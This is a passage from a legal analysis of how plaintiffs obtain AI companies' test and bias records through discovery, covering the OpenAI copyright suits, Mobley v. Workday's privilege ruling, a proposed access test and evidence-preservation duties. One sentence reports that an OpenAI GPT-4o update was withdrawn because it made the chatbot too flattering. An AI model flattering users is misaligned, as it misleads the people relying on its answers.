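A party that refuses a request does not have to produce anything until the other side gets a court order. The requesting lawyers must first try to resolve the dispute themselves. The Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* notes that many judges also hold a conference before they will accept a formal motion. If the dispute is still unresolved, the plaintiff files a motion to compel. The losing side usually pays the other's costs for the motion, unless its position was substantially justified.

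A magistrate judge, who assists the trial judge, often decides these motions. The losing party can ask the trial judge to overturn the decision, but the judge will do so only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. A company that disobeys an order risks penalties as severe as losing the case.

California's state courts, which have most of the ChatGPT injury suits, use similar tools under their own rules. They allow discovery of material "reasonably calculated" to lead to admissible evidence, a standard that federal courts replaced in 2015 with proportionality. California judges can still limit requests that cost too much.

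### Tests that nobody ran

Rule 34 does not ordinarily require a party to create new records. If a company never tested how its chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers, a plaintiff cannot use a document request to make the company run that test and report the results.

Courts do order companies to extract information from existing databases, though the limits are unclear. A hiring vendor that stores applicants' race and test scores might have to export both, and an expert could then calculate the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. But the tenant-screening company CoreLogic recorded race only for applicants its software had matched to a criminal record, so the plaintiffs in a housing discrimination suit could not compare them with other applicants.

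*K.W. v. Armstrong* shows most clearly that discovery can't produce tests the defendant never ran. People with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over a tool that had cut their care budgets. According to Cen and colleagues, the plaintiffs obtained the tool's training data, the weight of each variable, and the inputs and outputs for each participant. They did not obtain accuracy or bias tests, because the state had never run any. The state's lawyers had advised it to stop any testing or improvement during the suit. After the plaintiffs won, the court ordered the state to redesign the tool and test it regularly. A lawsuit can therefore lead to testing as a remedy, but the results come too late to be used as evidence in the case.

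Rule 34 also allows requests to "test" or "sample" evidence, so a plaintiff's expert can ask to run prompts through a preserved model, or paired résumés through a hiring tool, with limits on copying and on who sees the results. The plaintiff has to justify the access and design a test that the court will accept. If the expert is a consultant who will not testify, the other side ordinarily cannot discover the findings. Both sides can therefore test the system privately and withhold results that hurt them.

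### Trade secrets

Companies often object that test records would reveal trade secrets, information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. Federal law gives trade secrets no absolute protection from discovery. Under Rule 26(c), a court can forbid disclosure or limit it, for example to outside lawyers and experts. The company normally must show that disclosure would cause harm, and the plaintiff must then show that the information is relevant and necessary.

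California's state courts apply a test that can be harder on plaintiffs. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a plaintiff suing over an injury from a failed tire wanted the formula for its rubber. The appeals court refused because the plaintiff had not shown specifically why he needed the formula to prove his claim. A family has a better argument for obtaining test results than a model's source code, because the results bear directly on what the company knew.

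In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a federal suit over software that predicts how much care elderly patients need after leaving the hospital, the court refused to order production of the tool's data, rules, source code and medical guidelines, but it granted requests for documents about the tool's design, approval and use. Such documents may be better evidence than the code of whether anyone considered the risks.

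Conditions on access can also make that access useless. In the New Jersey case over the DNA software TrueAllele, the vendor offered to let the defense examine the code under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only. The terms also included $3 million in insurance coverage and automatic liability of $1 million. The court found that these conditions made meaningful review impossible. The case was criminal, but a developer could propose similar terms in a civil suit.

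### The copyright litigation against OpenAI

The fullest example of discovery from an AI developer is a group of suits filed in federal court in Manhattan by The New York Times, other publishers and book authors. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI copied their work to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces it. These are copyright suits rather than tort or discrimination cases, but the same federal discovery rules apply. Some of the disputed records are evaluation evidence, including output logs and tests of a filter meant to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text.

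The first disputes concerned training data. OpenAI gave the publishers' lawyers two virtual machines so they could search the data for the publishers' articles themselves. On November 14, 2024, after more than 150 hours of work, the publishers lost their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the lost data but not the folder structure or file names, so the publishers could not reliably use it to trace their articles. The publishers said OpenAI's engineers had erased the files, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the search environment.

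The publishers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements about its use of their works. The two sides eventually agreed on searches for publishers' web addresses and for matching six-word sequences. These searches miss paraphrased articles and some articles that other sites republished, but OpenAI had to take on more of the searching.

The parties fought longer over output logs. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, from then on, all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The trial judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. The general duty ended on September 26, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving logs linked to web domains that the news plaintiffs identified. The order only required OpenAI to preserve the logs, so the plaintiffs needed a separate order to see any of them.

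In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. She rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the sample and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works, ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the other conversations could bear on fair use, the defense that permits some copying without a license. She considered users' privacy adequately protected by the removal of identifying details, a confidentiality order and the sample's small size relative to the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) shows that she also ordered OpenAI to produce the sample to the author plaintiffs. Stein affirmed her rulings on January 5, 2026, finding them "neither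 clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports.

That ruling could also help injured users. A search for harmful conversations finds examples, but an expert needs the harmless conversations as well to calculate how often a chatbot fails.

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and to agree with the plaintiffs on how to remove users' identities. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits, quotes the order. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the logs as recently discovered. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they predate OpenAI's filter. They could therefore show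 how ChatGPT behaved without it.

The same order dealt with "Project Giraffe", OpenAI's work on the filter. OpenAI had chosen an engineer, Vinnie Monaco, to testify for the company about it. Wang (2026), in *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition*, found that he had not been "properly or sufficiently prepared". He had spent two to five hours preparing and had spoken only to lawyers. He could not estimate how many evaluations OpenAI had run on the filter, and he said "don't know" more than 40 times. OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times. Wang confirmed the additional three and a half hours of questioning that OpenAI had agreed to, and postponed a decision on penalties.

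The second session may have produced much more. According to a Ukrainian report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), Monaco allegedly revealed that OpenAI had already searched its training data for news articles and evaluated the results. He also allegedly said that OpenAI had assembled the 78 million conversations before the Times sued. In July the news plaintiffs asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding for two years that it could search its data (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). If the allegations are true, the plaintiffs spent much of that time trying to reconstruct tests that OpenAI had already run.

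The plaintiffs also lost some discovery disputes. In January 2026, Wang largely rejected requests to expand discovery, according to Law360. In February, Stein reversed Wang's ruling that OpenAI had waived attorney-client privilege over its deletion of two book datasets. Limits on discovery also protect plaintiffs. *Courts Are Starting To Define What "AI Discovery" Means* (Weberman, 2025) describes a ruling that the Times did not have to produce the prompts and outputs from its own AI tool. OpenAI had not shown that they were relevant, and checking tens of thousands of entries for privilege would have been disproportionate.

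Discovery did produce candid internal messages. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports one in which OpenAI's head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products. But an ordinary plaintiff could not expect to obtain as much, because large publishers can pay for years of motions and for experts to analyze millions of logs. Nearly three years after the Times sued, the parties were still filing summary judgment papers, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists deadlines into December 2026.

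### Recurring objections and a proposed test

Cen and colleagues examined thirteen cases or groups of cases to find out how often such disputes follow the same pattern. They started with cases they knew, news reports and a casebook on algorithms, then followed citations and used AI-assisted legal search tools. They included cases about older software and two Canadian visa cases because few AI suits have reached a final judgment. The researchers looked for significant disputes rather than a representative sample, so the selection is good for identifying arguments but cannot show how often courts refuse access.

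Companies and agencies objected to disclosure on two main grounds. The first was that the evidence was unnecessary, because a general description of the system was enough, the developer's own studies had already validated it, or people rather than software had made the decision. The second was that disclosure would expose trade secrets, compromise users' privacy or be technically burdensome. They also argued with plaintiffs over substitutes for direct access and over records that nobody had kept. Canada's immigration department, for example, deleted the spreadsheets from its visa-processing tool every day.

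Objections about need and cost together create the "Catch-22" that stalls many plaintiffs, and AI companies' seven advantages make it harder to escape. One of those advantages is expertise, since a plaintiff without an expert may not know which test to ask for.

A survey found that courts refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's source code in 21 of 24 disputes, all in criminal cases. Courts refused under every state standard for scientific evidence that the survey covered. The three orders for disclosure were among the more recent decisions, and in each case the defense could point to errors that independent review had found in similar software. These results are weak evidence of a civil plaintiff's chances of getting safety tests, because criminal defendants have narrower discovery rights than civil plaintiffs and source code is more sensitive than a test report.

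Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for access disputes. Suppose a family claims that a chatbot's design was defective and asks for the developer's self-harm test results.

The court first compares what each side has. It refuses the request if the family can already prove its claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has. Here the family has one set of chats, while the company has the model and the tests, so the request passes this step.

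The second step sets a baseline, which is the least access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. For this design claim, that might be permission to run prompts through the old model. The court then asks whether

$$\frac{\text{benefit of requested access}}{\text{risk of requested access}} \geq \frac{\text{benefit of baseline access}}{\text{risk of baseline access}}$$

Benefit is what the family would have to spend to get equivalent access by other means. Risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by its likelihood. With invented figures, access to the old model might be worth $500,000 to the family and carry an expected loss of $250,000 for the company, a ratio of 2. Reproducing the tests might cost the family $300,000, and a 10% chance that leaked test prompts would cost the company $1 million is an expected loss of $100,000. That ratio is 3, so the request passes.

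In the third step, the company can offer a substitute that is just as useful and has at least as good a ratio. For example, it could let the family's expert read the full results in a secure room. A summary of the scores would not be enough, because the expert could not check the grading. New tests of the current model would not be enough either.

The test gives judges a more orderly way to compare alternatives, but its use of numbers has weaknesses. The company is best placed to estimate its own risk, so it could inflate the figure. The ratio also ignores scale, so a request with ten times the benefit and ten times the risk gets the same score, even if the larger risk would be ruinous. No sum of money would let the family recreate what managers knew before release. In a failure-to-warn claim based on that knowledge, the company's test results may themselves be the baseline. The two ratios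 would then be equal, and the request would pass automatically.

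## Attorney-client privilege over bias tests in Mobley v. Workday

A plaintiff who shows that a company's test records are relevant and easy to produce may still not get them, because discovery excludes privileged material. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California applied the privilege to the software vendor's bias tests, including the data and code. Workday denies that its software discriminates, as ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports.

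### The tools and the agent theory

The tests concern software that helps employers sort job applications. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday gained two more tools, Spotlight and Fetch, when it bought HiredScore in 2024. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe Spotlight as a tool for reviewing candidates and Fetch as one that suggests people for open jobs.

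Employers make the hiring decisions, so Derek Mobley needed a legal reason to hold Workday, their software vendor, responsible. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She relied partly on the timing of Mobley's rejections, some of which arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application.

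Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, so the case depends on the tools' effects. The agent theory also helps the plaintiffs get records. If Workday had won dismissal, the plaintiffs would have had to subpoena it as a nonparty, and nonparties have extra protection against demands for records.

### The age collective and the customer lists

Mobley next asked to notify other older applicants so they could join his age claim. Lin agreed on May 16, 2025, in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). People with similar claims must opt in to a collective action, whereas a class action normally includes everyone who does not opt out. This collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and whom its tools did not recommend. Workday suggested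 that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people.

Workday also argued that the collective had no members, because its software does not recommend anyone. Lin replied that a "low" rating from Candidate Skills Match could amount to denying a recommendation.

Preliminary certification requires little more than a plausible complaint. Workday wanted the plaintiffs to show more evidence because some discovery had already taken place. Lin refused, partly because that higher standard would let a defendant withhold important documents until it had won the argument over certification. Workday can still ask her to break up the collective after discovery, when the plaintiffs will need real evidence that its members belong together.

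The parties then disputed which employers' applicants to include. Workday wanted to exclude people scored by HiredScore, which it called "a separate product, built on a wholly separate technology platform", according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*. Lin disagreed, and on July 29 ordered Workday to list the customers that used HiredScore's AI features, as Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) reports.

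The plaintiffs also proposed showing potential members a list of every employer that used Workday, so that members could identify the ones they had applied to. Workday objected that this would hurt its customers and its competitive position. According to HR Dive, Lin accepted that disclosing the general customer list could be prejudicial. Workday instead had to give a third-party administrator a list of the employers that had enabled the AI features, which the administrator would use to check who was eligible.

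### A year of slow discovery

By January 2026 the plaintiffs had a customer list but had done little with it. A week before their motion for class certification was due, they asked for another six months. Lin wrote in *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the evidence strongly suggested their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had not subpoenaed any outside companies, although Workday had given them the list on October 7. They appeared not to have downloaded whole volumes of documents for months after receiving them. They had also never filed a brief on the bias tests that the magistrate judge had requested the previous May.

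Workday was also still producing documents. The plaintiffs said it had provided its privilege log, the list of material it was withholding as privileged, only a few days before they asked for more time. Lin considered the request a close call, but she canceled the deadline and told the plaintiffs' lawyers to explain themselves. The lawyers disputed her criticism and said they were in "serious discussions" with the AARP Foundation and others about joining the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026).

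The plaintiffs moved to compel production of the bias tests on April 20, 2026, and the court ruled less than six weeks later. The ruling came thirty-nine months after the complaint, but that delay reflects the work a small legal team must do to get a ruling more than the time a court needs to decide such a dispute.

### Two orders about bias data

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles discovery in the case, ruled on the plaintiffs' requests in May 2025 and May 2026. The two orders covered different material.

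| Date | Material requested | Workday's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 19, 2025 | Group membership data for the evaluation data used to check "the model(s) in question" for bias | "No such data exists" | Court denied the request |
| May 19, 2025 | Internal data and audit documents | Attorney-client privilege and work product | Court asked for more briefing |
| May 19, 2025 | All applicant flow data for several companies | Workday does not own it, and privacy laws may forbid its release | Court asked for more briefing |
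| May 29, 2026 | Bias-testing data, code and results | Attorney-client privilege | Court denied the request |
| May 29, 2026 | Customers' applicant data | Workday does not control it | Court denied the request |
| May 29, 2026 | Workday's own workforce filings | Not relevant, and too burdensome | Court ordered production |

Workday's statement that "no such data exists" answered only the request for group membership data, meaning labels such as race or age for the people in the evaluation data. Workday was not denying that it had run tests. The statement therefore did not contradict Workday's claim of privilege over internal data and audit documents, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded in the same dispute.

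Both statements could be true in several ways. A tester can estimate applicants' race or sex from their names, or feed invented résumés into the tool, without records of real applicants' group membership. Workday may have read the word "model" narrowly, since it described its tool as an algorithm. The case also did not include the HiredScore tools until after the first order. Some data may also have once existed. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, an article by a law firm that defends employers, notes that the plaintiffs accused Workday of failing to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024.

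Neither order settles which explanation is right. Comparing how a tool treats two groups requires some way of assigning people to each group, so the plaintiffs have a good reason to ask a Workday witness how the testers assigned them.

### The reasoning behind the privilege ruling

Workday first argued that the tests were irrelevant, but Beeler disagreed. According to Favro's *AI Governance*, Beeler found that they had "probative value" even if they were "not the best evidence" of disparate impact, the unequal effect that the plaintiffs must prove. The remaining dispute was over privilege.

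Federal courts in California use an eight-part test, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out in *United States v. Ruehle* (2009). The privilege applies

1. when someone seeks legal advice
2. from a professional legal adviser acting as one,
3. to communications related to that purpose
4. made in confidence
5. by the client,
6. which the client can keep permanently protected
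7. from disclosure by the client or the adviser,
8. unless the client waives the protection.

The party claiming the privilege has to prove every element of it. In *Mobley*, the parties mainly disagreed about whether the tests were communications for legal advice and whether Workday had waived the privilege.

The plaintiffs argued that the tests were ordinary technical work. They said that data scientists had written the code, and that regulations rather than lawyers had determined how the testing worked. They also argued that giving a lawyer responsibility for a data file did not turn the file into legal advice. Beeler accepted that the code was "technical in nature" but held that it was still privileged.

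Beeler relied on a declaration from Workday's in-house counsel, which showed that lawyers had selected the data for the tests. She did not think that ordering a test would be enough for privilege. She drew on *Suboh v. BellSouth* (2004), in which a federal court in Georgia held that raw data behind a statistical analysis is not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyze it can be. Those choices may reveal what the lawyer is worried about. For example, if a vendor's lawyers test only sales jobs in two states, an opponent who sees the data can guess where they expect trouble.

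Workday also said that the overall purpose of the tests was to get legal advice, not to run the business. Only people who needed the data, code and results for that advice could see them, which supported its claim of confidentiality. Finally, Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator, which matters because a document prepared for a government agency is not a confidential request for advice. In *United States v. Richey* (2011), for example, the Ninth Circuit refused to protect an appraisal that a couple had attached to their tax return.

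The claim about purpose looks like the weakest part of this reasoning. A vendor has commercial reasons to test a hiring tool, because customers want assurance that using it won't lead to lawsuits and engineers need the results to fix it. The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Grand Jury* (2021) that when a communication has both a legal and a business purpose, the primary purpose decides whether it is privileged. Workday told the public about its bias testing, which suggests at least some business use. Beeler accepted Workday's account, but a plaintiff in another case might question the lawyer who signed the declaration or ask the judge to read a sample of the documents in private.

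### The fact sheet and the outside auditor

A company can waive privilege by revealing what it told its lawyers or what they told it. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had done this in its "AI Fact Sheet", a public document saying that it tests for bias. They thought it unfair for Workday to advertise the tests and then hide them.

Beeler held that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning "the mere existence of its bias testing outside of litigation". Disclosing that a company ran a test does not reveal the result, just as disclosing that it consulted a lawyer does not reveal the advice. Workday's claim to privilege would have been weaker if it had published the results or used them to defend itself in court.

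Beeler also rejected the plaintiffs' argument that Workday had waived privilege because an external auditor had received the 2023 testing data for Spotlight. A similar argument could easily succeed elsewhere. Sharing privileged material with an outsider normally waives the privilege unless the outsider is helping the lawyer give advice. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that a party that had shared privileged documents with prosecutors could not withhold them from an opponent. Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross (2026), in *Behind the Privilege Shield*, likewise suggest that a company could lose the privilege if it leaves the testing to outside consultants or discloses it to third parties. They add that the ruling does not cover raw factual data or reports to regulators.

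### Underlying facts and the OpenAI spreadsheet

The plaintiffs' main authority was *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Lawyers for Upjohn, a drug company, had sent its managers questionnaires about suspected bribes to foreign officials. The Supreme Court protected the answers from the tax authorities but said the privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so the authorities could still ask the managers about the payments.

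By that reasoning, a vendor cannot hide how its tool treats older applicants by telling its lawyers about it. Beeler agreed with the principle but thought *Upjohn* did not fit, because that case concerned what employees had told lawyers, not data sets that lawyers had put together. Her distinction is convincing for the selection of data but less convincing for the results. If a tool rates applicants over 40 "low" twice as often as younger ones, that is a fact about the tool regardless of who ordered the count.

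The rates and the lawyers' choices about what to test are hard to separate in practice, because a rate means little without knowing which applications it describes, and saying which ones reveals the lawyers' choices. But if the lawyers simply tested every application from one year, producing the results would reveal very little about their thinking, and the argument for privilege would be much weaker.

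A court in New York reached the opposite result in 2025, in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. One party claimed privilege over a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs, which it said reflected "requests for legal advice". The court decided that the spreadsheet was a business document, despite the apparent involvement of lawyers in making it. Favro reconciles this with *Mobley* on the ground that Workday's lawyers had guided the testing and selected the data, while the lawyers in the OpenAI case had made no meaningful contribution.

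That explanation is persuasive, and it helps the families suing over ChatGPT. A red-team report consists largely of prompts and outputs, and engineers often produce it to decide whether a model is ready for release. It therefore resembles the OpenAI spreadsheet much more than Workday's tests, unless the developer can show that lawyers chose what to test and needed the answers for legal advice.

Most of those families, however, are in California's state courts, where state privilege law applies. In *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that the privilege covered a lawyer's entire opinion letter, including its facts, and that a judge could not order the company to show the letter to the court to check the privilege claim. A plaintiff in those courts could still get the same facts from another source, but might find it harder to challenge a company's description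 of its own documents.

### Work product and self-critical analysis

Companies that lose an argument over attorney-client privilege can often still claim work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation by or for a party. Workday also claimed this protection in 2025, arguing that its lawyers had to curate the data.

Work-product protection is easier for a plaintiff to overcome than attorney-client privilege. It covers only material that a company prepared because it expected litigation. Routine tests before a product's release usually do not qualify, though tests that Workday ran after Mobley sued might. Plaintiffs can still obtain factual work product if they show that they substantially need it and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. They could make that argument if the vendor had since changed the tool and nobody could test the old version. A lawyer's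 opinions and theories get much stronger protection.

Beeler's choice between attorney-client privilege and work-product protection matters because the privilege has no exception for substantial need. Concern about revealing a lawyer's thinking has been central to work-product law since *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), but she used it to place the tests under attorney-client privilege, which the plaintiffs could not overcome by showing how badly they needed the tests. A court that treated the lawyers' selection as work product could have protected the lawyers' notes and still ordered Workday to produce the results.

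A third defense, the "self-critical analysis" privilege, is much weaker. It assumes that people will review their own mistakes more honestly if the review stays confidential. A federal trial court adopted it in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970) for staff meetings about patient care, but higher courts have mostly declined to follow. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to create a privilege for the peer reviews that universities use in tenure decisions. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews because companies have many other reasons to conduct them. A vendor that tests for bias without lawyers can therefore expect to hand over the results.

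### Relying on the tests at trial

The privilege also limits what Workday can say in its own defense. In *Chevron v. Pennzoil* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that a party cannot rely on its lawyers' advice to win a case and then refuse to let the other side see that advice. A federal court in California applied the same rule to an employer in *Walker v. County of Contra Costa* (2005). The county had to disclose its lawyer's investigation of a discrimination complaint because it wanted to argue in its defense that it had investigated the complaint properly.

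Workday would face the same choice if it told a jury that its tests had found no bias. If it disclosed only the favorable tests, it might have to disclose the others too. Under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that deliberately discloses privileged material in a federal case may have to disclose other material on the same subject if fairness requires considering them together.

Workday can avoid waiving privilege fairly easily by hiring an expert to run a new analysis for trial and never mentioning the old tests. The plaintiffs would be entitled to the facts and data that the expert considered, and could challenge the method, but the earlier results would stay privileged as long as the expert had not used them. The threat of waiver is therefore much more useful against a company that has already touted its test results in court than against one whose lawyers have avoided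 mentioning them.

### Applicant data and workforce filings

With the applicant data, the plaintiffs could have run their own tests instead of relying on Workday's. Beeler denied their request for the data too, because she found that Workday did not control it.

Beeler based her decision on Workday's contract with its customers. According to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), the contract provides that the customer "owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content". It also requires Workday to keep that content confidential unless the law requires disclosure, and lets customers go to court to stop a release. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday could produce the data under a court order. Beeler answered that this did not give Workday a legal right to obtain the data on demand, which is how the Ninth Circuit defines control.

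The plaintiffs' argument was somewhat circular, since the control that would justify the order would exist only if the court issued it. They had a better argument about possession. Rule 34 covers documents in a party's possession or custody as well as those in its control, and Workday stores each customer's data in a separate part of its own system.

This refusal also makes the privilege ruling harder on the plaintiffs. In *Upjohn*, the tax authorities were denied the questionnaires but could get the facts from the managers. In *Mobley*, the facts are in the applicant data, which the plaintiffs could not get from Workday either.

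The plaintiffs did get Workday's own EEO-1 reports, the annual counts of employees by job category, race and sex that larger private employers must send to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They also got its documents for the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which checks whether federal contractors follow employment rules. Because Workday hires with the same AI tools its customers use, Beeler found the filings relevant to whether the company knew that the tools might produce demographic disparities.

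The EEO-1 reports are weak evidence of how the software works. They show who works at Workday, not who applied or how the tools rated them, and they do not include age, the subject of the plaintiffs' most advanced claim. The OFCCP documents may be more useful, because contractors have long had to analyze their applicants and hires by race and sex. Workday had prepared both sets for the government, so it could hardly claim they were confidential requests for legal advice.

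### Judge Lin's review and the summer rulings

The plaintiffs asked Lin to overturn Beeler's order on June 12, 2026. Three days later, Lin told Workday to respond on possession, which suggests she found this point less clear than the rest. On June 24, according to Houston Harbaugh, she called Beeler's decision "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law".

Lin's approval adds some weight to the magistrate judge's discovery order but does not make it binding precedent. The Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that even a district judge's decision does not bind the same judge in a different case. Other judges may follow the order because there are few rulings on privilege and AI tests. The order depends heavily on one company's declaration, though, and a vendor with looser procedures could lose under the same legal reasoning.

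The plaintiffs did better on their claims. On June 22, Lin let them proceed under California's employment discrimination law, even for applicants who live elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin also allowed a disability claim about software that infers poor health from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck the theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own staff, because she had not given the plaintiffs permission to add either. Beeler had also found the workforce filings relevant under the agent theory, so losing the employer theory should not affect those filings.

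The age claim survived a more basic challenge on March 6, when, according to HR Dive, Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that only employees can. In July, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to let Workday appeal immediately, because a mid-case appeal would not move the case forward. If the Ninth Circuit eventually disagrees with Lin, the nationwide age collective could collapse after years of discovery. The plaintiffs have since filed a fourth amended complaint, and Workday has denied all liability.

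### Evidence the plaintiffs can still get

Employers are the most promising source. Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025) mentions that Workday had suggested subpoenaing the companies where the plaintiffs applied. The plaintiffs had begun doing this by May 2026, but some companies told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work the problem out together. One solution would be for an employer to authorize Workday to export its records, since the employer owns the data under the contract.

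Pursuing an employer that refuses can be expensive. The plaintiffs must usually ask a court near where the employer has to comply, so a dispute with twenty companies could mean motions in many courts. Pursuing only a well-chosen sample of large employers would be cheaper, although Workday would probably argue that the sample did not represent the rest.

An expert with the applicants' ratings and ages could compare how often the tools favor older and younger people who apply for similar jobs. The expert would not need names, as the plaintiffs conceded in their subpoenas, and would not always need birth dates. In a suit against Google, the same federal court told the parties to work out how to use graduation dates as a stand-in for age when they identified applicants to notify.

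The plaintiffs can also question Workday's engineers under oath. Privilege would not stop the plaintiffs from asking what information a tool uses, when Workday changed the tool and who approved the change. An engineer could refuse to describe what the lawyers concluded from a test, but if Workday changed Candidate Skills Match a month later, the engineer could not use privilege to avoid saying so.

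The plaintiffs probably cannot replace evidence of what Workday knew. Under the age discrimination statute, workers can recover double their lost pay if the violation was willful. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993) that a violation is willful if the defendant knew its conduct was illegal or recklessly disregarded that possibility. A new analysis might prove that the tools disadvantaged older applicants in 2022, but it could not prove that anyone at Workday had seen such results at the time. The tests that might prove this are the ones Beeler held privileged.

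## Preservation duties and sanctions for missing records

The law requires both sides in a lawsuit to keep relevant evidence, and judges can impose sanctions for spoliation if they don't. This duty exists because a court can't order a company to hand over records it has permanently deleted. Workday's privileged bias tests still exist, so an appeals court could one day order the company to hand them over.

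### When the duty begins

A company may delete old files if it has no reason to expect a lawsuit. According to a California federal ruling summarized by the law firm Sidley, a party must preserve evidence that it knows, or reasonably should know, is relevant to pending or reasonably anticipated litigation. A letter from a plaintiff's lawyer is enough to trigger this duty. A report that a user died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot is probably enough too, especially once other families have sued over the same model.

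The duty to preserve records can begin well before anyone files a complaint. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a discrimination case, a federal court in New York found that the bank should have expected the suit about four months before the employee went to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. By then, colleagues had already started labeling emails about her as attorney-client privileged. The bank lost some of the emails, and the judge allowed an adverse inference, meaning the jury could assume the lost emails would have hurt the bank's case. The jury awarded $29.3 million.

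A company's claim of work-product protection for a test report can similarly establish when its duty to preserve began. In *Siani v. State Farmingdale College* (2014), another federal court in New York held that if litigation was foreseeable enough for work-product protection, it was also foreseeable enough to trigger the duty to preserve.

### What an AI company has to keep

Once the duty begins, the company must suspend automatic deletion of relevant material, which for an AI system includes more than the test reports.

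A model's name doesn't identify its exact version, because developers change models without renaming them. Two weeks after Adam Raine's death, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it made the chatbot too flattering. An expert who tested that update for the Raines would have the wrong version. The expert would also need the hidden instructions, safety filters and randomness settings in use at the time, since the same model can behave quite differently when these change.

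Test scores need similar context: the questions, the model's answers and the grading instructions. Output logs take up the most space, and companies often promise users they will delete them, which is partly why OpenAI fought the order to keep its logs in the copyright litigation.

That order covered logs but not models. A retired model should be much cheaper to keep. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which costs less than $100 a month at ordinary cloud prices. Running the model again is harder than storing it, because it may depend on software and chips that the developer has since replaced. A plaintiff who wants to test an old model should therefore ask early that the developer keep it in working order, and seek a court order if the developer refuses. An order also makes it harder for the developer to claim later that it didn't know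 what to keep.

Plaintiffs have the same duty to preserve evidence. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over an airbag because the plaintiff had neither preserved the car nor given GM a chance to inspect it before it was repaired. In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com* (2022), a federal judge in Arizona partly granted the company's request for sanctions against the plaintiff, a former employee who had deleted Facebook posts and messages. A family suing over a chatbot should keep the victim's phone and leave the account open.

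### Lost data under Rule 37(e)

In federal court, Rule 37(e) governs the loss of electronic data. Some courts used to allow an adverse inference when a party had merely been negligent. Since December 2015, as Allman (2020) explains, they have needed to find an "intent to deprive" the other side of the information before using the harshest measures. A judge works through the following questions:

| Question | If no | If yes |
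|---|---|---|
| Did the party have a duty to preserve the data when it was lost? | No sanction under this rule | Continue |
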